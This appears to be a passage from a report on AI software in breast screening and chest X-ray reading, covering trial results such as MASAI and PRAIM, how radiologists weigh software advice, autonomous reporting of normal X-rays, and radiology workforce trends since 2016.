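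Finding more cancers can harm patients through overdiagnosis, which means detecting a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The woman then receives treatment she did not need. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, whose cells have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of these with the software and 45 without it. Hernström and colleagues report that the lowest grade of in situ cancer did not increase, and that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. This makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely but does not rule it out, because some small invasive cancers would never have caused harm either.

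### The interval cancer result

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the result for the 105,934 women randomised, apart from 19 whom they excluded. Over two years, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the control group:

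82 / 53,043 = 1.55 per 1,000

93 / 52,872 = 1.76 per 1,000

ratio = 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18)

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%, so the software would pass if the data ruled out a ratio of interval cancer rates above 1.20. It passed narrowly, with the upper end of the confidence interval at 1.18. The trial does not exclude a ratio of 1.18, which would mean about 17 more interval cancers in a group of this size.

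The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although The Lancet's press release, which ecancer reproduces, presented the ratio of 0.88 as a 12% reduction and many news reports repeated it. The ratio's confidence interval extends from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it includes no difference. The p-value of 0.41 means that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. As a rough check, counts of rare events vary by about their square root, so the difference between 82 and 93 has a standard deviation of √(82 + 93), or about 13, which is larger than the observed difference of 11. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, also calls the reduction nonsignificant.

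The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), fewer large ones (38 and 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 and 59). Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in the release that earlier detection "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers" between screenings. The pattern is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptive, and by the same rough calculation each difference could be due to chance.

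The improvement in sensitivity is better supported. With interval cancers counted as missed, sensitivity was 80.5% with the software (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355; p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Most of that gain comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI-supported group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so may be cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening, in which case the software led to an earlier diagnosis. Some may be overdiagnosed. The next round should help to distinguish these explanations, because fewer cancers should be found then if the software is detecting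 them early. Lång told AuntMinnie that the team plans to study that round and is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier images (Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*).

### Germany's study without randomisation

All the Swedish sites used the same program and the same make of mammography machine, and nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. PRAIM, a much larger German study, covered more varied conditions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Vara, which makes the software, is among the authors' affiliations.

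Two radiologists still read every examination in PRAIM. Vara's program tagged more than half of them as normal. It also had a "safety net" for examinations it classified as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and the radiologist had to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and those cases led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

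After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose, examination by examination, whether to use the software. The tag was visible in their worklist, and some read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their old viewer for the rest. This put more of the suspicious examinations in the comparison group. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. The recall rate was higher with the software than without it before weighting (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4) and slightly lower afterwards.

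The researchers checked their method in several ways, including a placebo analysis in which the apparent effect almost disappeared, as it should. But weighting can correct only for measured differences, whereas randomisation also balances unmeasured ones on average. PRAIM is good evidence that the software works in ordinary German practice without obvious harm, but it is weaker evidence than MASAI of how many more cancers the software finds.

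PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. Detection of in situ cancer rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, more than half of the total increase, while the rise in invasive cancer was not statistically significant. In Sweden, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the concern and say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the additional detections prevent later cancers.

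### Software in place of a reader

Other trials have gone further than MASAI by using the software as an independent reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study from 2023, one radiologist plus the software found slightly more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Its senior author, Fredrik Strand, concluded that AI has "the ability to assist and replace radiologist reads" (AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*).

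Britain has similar evidence from stored images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's program on 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. The program found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, while the first human reader found 43.7%. These figures are lower than the Swedish ones partly because they describe single readers and because a longer follow-up includes more cancers that appeared after the mammogram. In a simulation, using the program as the second reader raised detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. The researchers then ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its cut-off because the new images differed from the old ones. A hospital that used the original cut-off would not have got the performance reported in the study.

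The boldest design was tested in Córdoba, Spain, where the software cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the trial, which included 31,301 women and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Two radiologists read the remaining examinations with the software's support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

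The number of radiologists who read each image, leaving aside consensus and arbitration, differs between these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Lower-risk image | Highest-risk image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 2 | 2 |
| PRAIM, Germany | 2 | 2 |
| MASAI, Sweden | 1 | 2 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 1 | 1 |
| Córdoba, Spain | 0 | 2 |

In the Córdoba trial, the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. This meant seven more recalls per 1,000 women screened to find one more cancer, whereas in MASAI nearly every additional recall was matched by an additional cancer. The Córdoba trial applied both methods to the same images, according to its abstract on the site of France's Institut national du cancer, so its comparison of detection is precise. But two radiologists also read the examinations that the software had cleared, and could recall a woman whose cancer it had missed. Follow-up of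 these women therefore cannot show how many interval cancers there would be if nobody read the low-risk images.

The German data strongly support letting software clear normal examinations without a radiologist. In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists read them anyway, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 women recalled. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if every examination tagged normal had gone unread, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. These results were calculated rather than tested in a trial, and the 20 women would have been diagnosed later. But a screening programme that read only the remaining examinations could use the time saved to look harder for cancers elsewhere.

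A health service can also use the software to add a reading instead of removing one. In the British GEMINI study, two people read every mammogram as usual, and senior readers checked it again if the software flagged a woman whom the first two had cleared (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). This arrangement aims to find more cancers, but it gives radiologists more work.

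### Workflow improvement or partial replacement

Jessie Gommers, first author of the 2026 MASAI paper, said in the press release that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still reads each mammogram. The protocol required that reading, and the study had no software-alone group, so no result could have supported full replacement.

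The trial did test partial replacement, and Hernström and colleagues describe the aim as "replacing part of human screen reading with AI". About nine in ten women in the AI-supported group, selected using the software's risk score, had one human reading instead of the usual two. This removed about 48,000 readings in 20 months. At 5,000 readings a year, a typical load for these radiologists, that is the screening work of nearly six people.

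This change does not require anyone to lose a job. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and guidelines now recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies, which will add to the workload. Gommers expects radiologists to use the time for other clinical tasks and suggests that waiting times might fall, but MASAI did not measure either. The time saved is probably less than 44%, because the readings avoided are mostly the easy ones. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other.

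The remaining radiologist reads most examinations without a second reader's check and has the software's score on screen before starting. A low score could lead the radiologist to dismiss a real cancer (automation bias), or it could prevent a needless recall. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that "normal" tags may reduce recalls in this way. Lång's team is running the program on the control group's images to find out how the scores affected radiologists' decisions in MASAI.

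The Swedish arrangement would save no readings in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. It would add a second reading for the top tenth, so 1,000 examinations would need 1,100 readings. American clinics can reduce the number of readings only if radiologists leave some images unread, as in Córdoba. A New York proposal for first reads by software raises the question of whether to allow this. MASAI also does not show how many more cancers an American radiologist would find with the software, because it compared the Swedish arrangement with reading by two radiologists.

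Cost-effectiveness is also uncertain. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quotes the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who praises MASAI but notes that it covered one country and one program and did not assess cost-effectiveness. Lång has said her team is now working on the costs. A modelling study from Singapore, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, found that software alone gave the greatest health gains but produced many more false positives and cost more. Radiologists working with the software offered the best value. Cost-effectiveness in any country will depend on what it pays for radiologists, software and follow-up tests.

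A British trial called EDITH should address several of these gaps. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and plans to include about 660,000 women at some 30 centres. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), it will randomly assign clinic days to standard double reading, to software in place of the second reader, or to triage much like MASAI's. Different centres will use different programs, and the researchers will measure costs and follow interval cancers for three years. The trial will accept at most 2 more recalls per 1,000 women; the increase was about 1.5 in MASAI and 7 in Córdoba.

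The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) states that the software is as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer in a mammogram, but that a person will still look at every image in the trial. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed the trial and warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Enrolment is due to run until late 2028. According to Zhang, the health service will change how it reads mammograms only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

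## Reading chest X-rays: assisting the radiologist or dividing the cases

In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram and could see the software's output. Many hospitals likewise keep a clinician on every case because they assume a clinician with software does better than either alone. Research on chest X-rays has tested that assumption unusually directly.

Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*), and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in Britain have waited more than 30 days for a report. The task's input is an image, and its output is a list of findings, each marked present or absent. The reference standard is weaker than in breast screening, where a biopsy can show whether the patient has cancer. Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive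 test, so researchers usually score readers against a panel of specialists.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the software's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

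The software was CheXpert, a 2019 research model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. From the image alone, it estimated the probability of each finding. Radiologists first studied 50 examples of its output, then gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied the reference standard, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

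CheXpert's area under the curve was 0.85, which means it had an 85% chance of scoring a random patient with a finding higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' reached 0.88, so each set of probabilities contained information that the other lacked.

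The radiologists did not achieve that gain themselves. With the software, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the software's, but their average error did not change significantly. They also took about 4% longer on a task that averaged 2.8 minutes. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Radiologists' average performance barely changed because gains on some X-rays offset losses on others. They did better when the software gave a finding a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it harmed the performance of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

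### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people combine two probabilities. The model uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Suppose 20% of patients have a finding (odds of 1 to 4) and the software gives one patient a probability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1). The software's evidence has multiplied the odds by 16. If a radiologist's own reading gave 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and the software's evidence is entirely new, the combined odds should be 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

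The radiologists in the experiment behaved roughly as follows:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(software's multiplier) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

A radiologist who made full use of both sources would give each a weight of 1. A weight of 0.26 reduces the multiplier from 16 to about 2, so the radiologist in the example reaches 67% instead of 94%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

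Some readings got worse because radiologists treated the software's output as an independent second opinion, even though it was based on the same image and may have reflected the same shadow they had noticed. Giving the software's output too little weight cannot alone explain the harm, because a radiologist who underweights good evidence still adjusts in the right direction.

Suppose the software gives 40% to another patient about whom the radiologist is 50% sure. In a group of 100 such patients, 50 have the finding. If the software gives 40% to 10 of those 50 and to 20 of the 50 without the finding, only 10 of these 30 patients have it, so the right estimate is 33%. When the radiologist already suspects the finding, a middling probability from the software is therefore a reason for doubt. A radiologist who treats the 40% as independent evidence would instead raise the estimate, because 40%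 is above the 20% average. With the weights above, the estimate would rise to 56%, so the advice would mislead the radiologist despite being given little weight.

Some radiologists make these errors more than others, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the software. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper covering 140 radiologists and 15 findings, Yu, Moehring, Banerjee and colleagues examined which radiologists benefited. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than strong ones. The software's mistakes mattered more, since inaccurate predictions made radiologists perform worse overall and on half of the individual findings.

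A hospital therefore cannot use seniority to decide who should get the software. A better guide may be how realistically radiologists judge their own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues cite Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which linked greater realism to larger gains. But Yu and Martin both reanalysed data from the original experiment, so the three papers are one body of evidence.

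That experiment's limits also affect both sides of the comparison. CheXpert is old, and it gave radiologists only a number, whereas many commercial products also mark the suspicious area. But its developers had trained it on Stanford images, and the test patients came from Stanford too, so it may have performed better than it would in another hospital. The radiologists had only a short introduction to it, and with months of use they might have learned when to trust it.

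### Newer software and longer use

Commercial software has moved well beyond CheXpert. In June 2026, the FDA gave a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review, to a program from the company Aidoc that drafts the text of a chest X-ray report (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that the agency has also cleared one of the first chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. When software is more accurate, radiologists have fewer of its mistakes to accept, but they lose more by ignoring it. Neither decision shows how well radiologists perform with these products.

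Evidence on long-term use comes from a related task, finding blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an FDA-approved program. The share of flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

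This may mean that neglect fades as radiologists learn how good the software is. It could equally mean that they have stopped checking it carefully, since they can agree with the software when it is wrong. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is an insensitive measure because most readings do not decide whether a patient lives. Radiologists still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the software's positive results and others accepting nearly all of them.

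In the study, the time radiologists spent on each scan stayed stable, while the number of scans each one read per month nearly doubled. Total volume rose by only 16%, so if the figures cover the same scans, fewer radiologists must have been sharing them. One reason speed may not improve is that somebody has to track down every detection and decide whether it is real, according to Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

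### Dividing the work

If radiologists use the software's probability badly, a hospital can train them to use it better or stop showing it to them. Agarwal and colleagues modeled the second policy for cloudy areas in the lungs, using the software's probability to assign each case to the software alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the software. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding.

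If a miss costs less than $100, the software should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists. But even when misses are so costly that the $10 no longer matters, radiologists should read only 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the software's output. The software should decide the rest because it is more accurate on them.

This result depends on the errors radiologists make now. If they combined the two probabilities perfectly, the best policy at $10,000 per miss would assign 79% of cases to a radiologist with the software. The calculation also treats one finding at a time, while a chest X-ray may show several. The result is a strong argument against assuming that assistance helps, but it gives weaker support for any particular division of cases.

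Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol turned the idea into a general proposal in a 2025 editorial, *Beyond Assistance*. They call it role separation, and it has three versions:

- The software works first, for example by preparing the case, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist interprets the image first and the software does later work, such as drafting the report.
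- The software handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

The aim is to give the radiologist and the AI separate parts of the work, because combining their efforts can lead to "automation neglect and automation bias", according to the editorial quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that the most promising way to divide the work is by case. MASAI already comes close to this, since low-risk and high-risk mammograms follow different routes.

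The two sequential versions solve less of the problem. If the software first summarises the patient's history, the radiologist still depends on what the summary includes. Having the radiologist read the X-ray first keeps the software from influencing the first impression, but if the software then gives its own opinion, the radiologist still has to combine the two. The seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) all used that order, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the software's advice and then made a final decision.

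Dividing the cases may change how radiologists read, because those who receive only the cases the software could not settle will expect them to be hard. Agarwal and colleagues leave this effect to future work.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used an online fact-checking experiment to study which cases to automate. The best policy automated the cases on which the software was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. Unlike most of the radiology assignments, it also showed people the software's prediction, but this added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. People made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, and they discounted the software mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Fact-checking is very different from radiology, but both experiments support automating cases on which the software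 is confident.

Rajpurkar does not think software can yet take over the full range of a radiologist's work. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, he says "We're not there yet" about systems that could match a senior medical resident. He also suggests that independent bodies might certify such systems. Software already clears normal X-rays, which is a much narrower job.

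### Normal X-rays without a radiologist's report

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained the European CE mark for autonomous use in March 2022. It writes the final report for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and removes them from the radiologist's list. All other X-rays go to a radiologist as usual. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* describes introducing the program in stages. The program first runs on a hospital's old images, then writes reports that staff monitor, and only then works alone.

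The key decision is how confident the software must be before it clears an X-ray. With a strict threshold, it misses few abnormalities but leaves most of the normal X-rays for radiologists.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested ChestLink on 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal. According to counts in Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, ChestLink cleared 120 of the normal X-rays and 10 of the abnormal ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 99.1%, but it removed only 130 X-rays, or 8.5% of the total. (The review gives 28% as the share it sorted, which is actually the share of normal X-rays it cleared.)

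About 1 in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, despite the high sensitivity, because most patients in this sample had abnormal X-rays. Some of these errors may have been trivial, since the study counted even long-standing changes and anatomical variants as abnormal.

A year later, the same group tested a different commercial program on X-rays from 1,961 patients in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues). Of these X-rays, 730 were unremarkable, meaning they showed at most minor findings from a list set in advance. The researchers adapted the program to give a single probability and tried several thresholds. The numbers of missed X-rays below are calculated from the sensitivities they reported.

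| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays missed | Share of all X-rays removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | about 1 of 1,231 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | about 12 of 1,231 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | about 25 of 1,231 | 21% |

Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one removes 165 more normal X-rays but adds about 11 misses. Moving from the middle threshold to the loosest removes only another 41 and adds about 13 misses, which is a much worse trade-off.

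Radiologists also miss abnormal X-rays, and their original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, well below any setting in the table. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity, it and the radiologists each missed 158 abnormal X-rays. A specialist graded 27 of the software's misses as critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. Louis Plesner, quoted by HCPLive, says this is probably because radiologists, unlike the software, consider the patient's clinical situation when they interpret an image.

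Matching a radiologist's overall sensitivity is therefore not enough for safety. The software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to make no more critical misses than the radiologists did, and all the settings in the table meet that condition. However, Plesner and colleagues tested the software on stored images, and they call for a prospective study.

The benefit is larger where more patients are healthy. Oxipit reports a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays, nearly half of them normal, in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. That would remove about 18% of all the X-rays from the radiologists' workload, and roughly 1 in 170 of the automated reports would be wrong.

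In routine operation in Moscow, software sorted 54.8% of 575,549 preventive X-rays as normal, including 290 that were abnormal. Vasilev and colleagues, who ran both this study and the 2026 review, conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice. The low number of misses supports their conclusion, but the 100% specificity they report is hard to believe. It implies that all the X-rays the software did not clear, about 45% of the total, were abnormal, although their review gives the usual share in screening as 1% to 20%. The study probably counted at least some healthy people as abnormal because the software had not cleared their X-rays.

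Automating a large share of reports does not by itself show that a system works well. An Indian program in the same review classified 99.8% of about a million X-rays as normal, but missed a third of the abnormal ones.

Autonomous use has begun but remains unusual. Oxipit says that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has adopted it, and the imaging company Sectra (2026) bought Oxipit in April 2026. Other hospitals tend to keep radiologists reading the X-rays. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), in England, introduced a program in August 2026 that can identify up to 124 findings, but uses it only to support staff and help set priorities.

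*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes an intermediate arrangement at a Singapore clinic. Since January 2025, primary care doctors there have been able to act on an X-ray that the software classifies as normal before a radiologist reports it. The radiologist's report follows by the next day. Patients get an earlier answer and the radiologist can still catch a mistake, but the radiologist's workload does not fall.

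### Rare findings, context and responsibility

Unlike software that looks for one disease, software that declares an X-ray normal must detect anything that could be wrong. Rare abnormalities are a problem because the training and test data contain few examples of them. If a test includes ten cases of a rare condition, a program that misses a quarter of such cases still has about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Finding no misses in 2,000 patients is therefore weak evidence that a program can detect conditions that affect one patient in several thousand.

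Radiologists also miss rare conditions, and the software can hold back an X-ray that looks unusual without identifying the disease. Monitoring after introduction can supply the missing numbers. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software has cleared. If the software cleared 2,000 X-rays a year at a single hospital, with a true error rate of 1 in 180, radiologists who re-read 100 of them each year would find about one error every two years. That is too few to tell whether the rate had doubled, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

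The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues directly supports the objection about clinical context, since radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's history. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Software that correctly reported this patient's X-ray as normal could still falsely reassure the referring doctor.

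Hospitals can reduce this risk by sending patients with worrying symptoms straight to a radiologist, whatever the software's result. Nash and colleagues also propose that the treating clinician should be able to request a radiologist's review of any automatic report. Radiologists do not always have the context either, since some requests include no clinical information. The need for context is a good reason to exclude some patients from automation, but not to have a radiologist read every normal X-ray.

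Responsibility is harder to settle. The instructions for commercial products usually make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision, which makes little sense when no professional has seen the image. The manufacturer could accept liability, as the maker of IDx-DR does by contract for eye screening, or the hospital could. Nash and colleagues report that there is no established framework for deciding between them. They also state that radiation rules in Britain require a human to sign each report, so autonomous reporting is currently illegal there. The position looks less clear in practice, because two English hospital trusts began using a program in 2022 and 2023 that can issue its own authorised reports.

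Patients may also object. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. British data protection law gives people a right to opt out of significant decisions made solely by a machine, so a hospital would need another way to read the X-rays of patients who opt out.

When radiologists no longer read the normal X-rays, a larger share of their remaining work is difficult. Nash and colleagues warn that this could increase fatigue, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal chest may become less sure of what one looks like. Trainees need normal cases for the same reason. Mixing some software-cleared X-rays back into the ordinary worklist would help with both problems and also provide the safety check, though it would use some of the time saved.

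## The radiologist's job since 2016: forecasts of replacement and what happened

Hospitals would seem to need fewer radiologists if software can take over one of the two readings of most mammograms and clear some normal chest X-rays. Two forecasts in 2016 went further and predicted that software would soon do much of radiologists' work.

### What the forecasts said

Computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference in Toronto in 2016. According to the transcript in *Is the Singularity Near?*, he said "People should stop training radiologists now" because within five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He then added that it might take ten years. Data Skeptic also includes the ten-year figure, which many later news reports omit.

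In September 2016 the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar forecast, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" (quoted in Health Imaging's *3 ways machine learning will disrupt radiology*). Both groups mainly interpret digital images, which a hospital can feed straight into an algorithm. Obermeyer and Emanuel expected the displacement to take "years, not decades" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care*). They expected slower progress in general diagnosis, where the right answer is often unclear, than in radiology, where a growth is either malignant or benign. Two years later, Ghassemi and colleagues made much the same case for starting with well-defined tasks.

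The economist Joshua Gans, who attended Hinton's talk, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that software would do the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction has partly come true, since software now matches or beats most radiologists on particular findings. Obermeyer and Emanuel's claim that an algorithm could replace the second reader of a mammogram has held up especially well.

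American radiologists train for five or six years. If the United States had followed the advice and stopped taking new trainees in 2016, it would by now have lost about five yearly classes of more than 1,000 doctors each from a workforce of about 38,000.

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that his forecast had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it supports his advice to stop training radiologists only if image analysis is nearly the whole job.

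### Numbers, posts and pay

The United States has more radiologists than it did before the forecasts. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* covers a Yale study that counted 34,328 in practice in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%. The population also grew, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology, using different data, found that the number of radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

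Training posts grew faster, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. Programmes offered a record 1,478 in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). But APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, counts 15.5% fewer applicants for diagnostic radiology than in 2023. Even so, AuntMinnie (2026) reports 1,741 applicants for the 1,083 posts in the largest diagnostic category, and programmes filled 98% of those posts.

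Employers are short of qualified radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

The pattern is the same in Britain, though with less money. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, covers every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS). It reports a consultant workforce equivalent to 4,396 full-time doctors. That workforce has grown by an average of 3.9% a year since 2020, while the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, has grown by 5.9% a year. Eleven doctors applied for each training post in 2025, compared with about four in 2013.

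The college, a professional body that wants more posts, estimates that the NHS is short of 2,313 consultants, or 32% of the number it needs. This is not a count of vacancies. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze, twice the share in 2024, and the college blames hospital finances. Meanwhile the NHS spent £362 million on overtime, temporary doctors and outside companies to get scans read, which the college calculates would have paid more than 3,000 consultants.

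### Reading is part of the job

One explanation for the growth is that radiologists do much more than read images. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and checking requests. British clinical directors say consultants spend 48% of their time on reporting, 16% on meetings where specialists discuss patients' diagnosis and treatment, and 10% on advising the doctors who request scans.

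These figures explain why radiologists have not disappeared, but not why there are more of them. If software did all the reading in a British department and the number of scans stayed the same, the department could do its remaining work with about half as many consultants. When software automates one or two tasks, "you just expand the time you spend on the other tasks", the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez, but an employer could cut posts instead.

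The averages also don't show that some jobs consist almost entirely of reading. Jeff Chang, who founded the software company Rad AI, spent a decade reading 150 to 200 studies on each night shift. In Britain, consultants' jobs at companies that read scans remotely are the most exposed to automation, but so far they are also among the fastest growing. 654 consultants now work mainly for these companies, more than twice as many as five years ago.

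### Narrow products and little time saved

Most radiology software detects one finding in one kind of image. Mousa counted more than 700 programs cleared by the FDA in 2025, and about 60% dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans. A radiologist would need dozens of programs to cover an ordinary day's work. A program's performance can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developers did not use.

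The British census supports this explanation. Software helps to interpret images in 58% of departments. In those departments, 13% of directors said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly three-quarters saw no change. One radiologist described having to check the software's reading of stroke scans, often concluding that it was wrong, and then explain this in the report.

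These are directors' impressions rather than measured times, and some departments had only just installed their software. The explanation is also becoming weaker as products cover more findings. The English hospital's program, for example, checks a chest X-ray for more than a hundred.

### Law, insurance and payment

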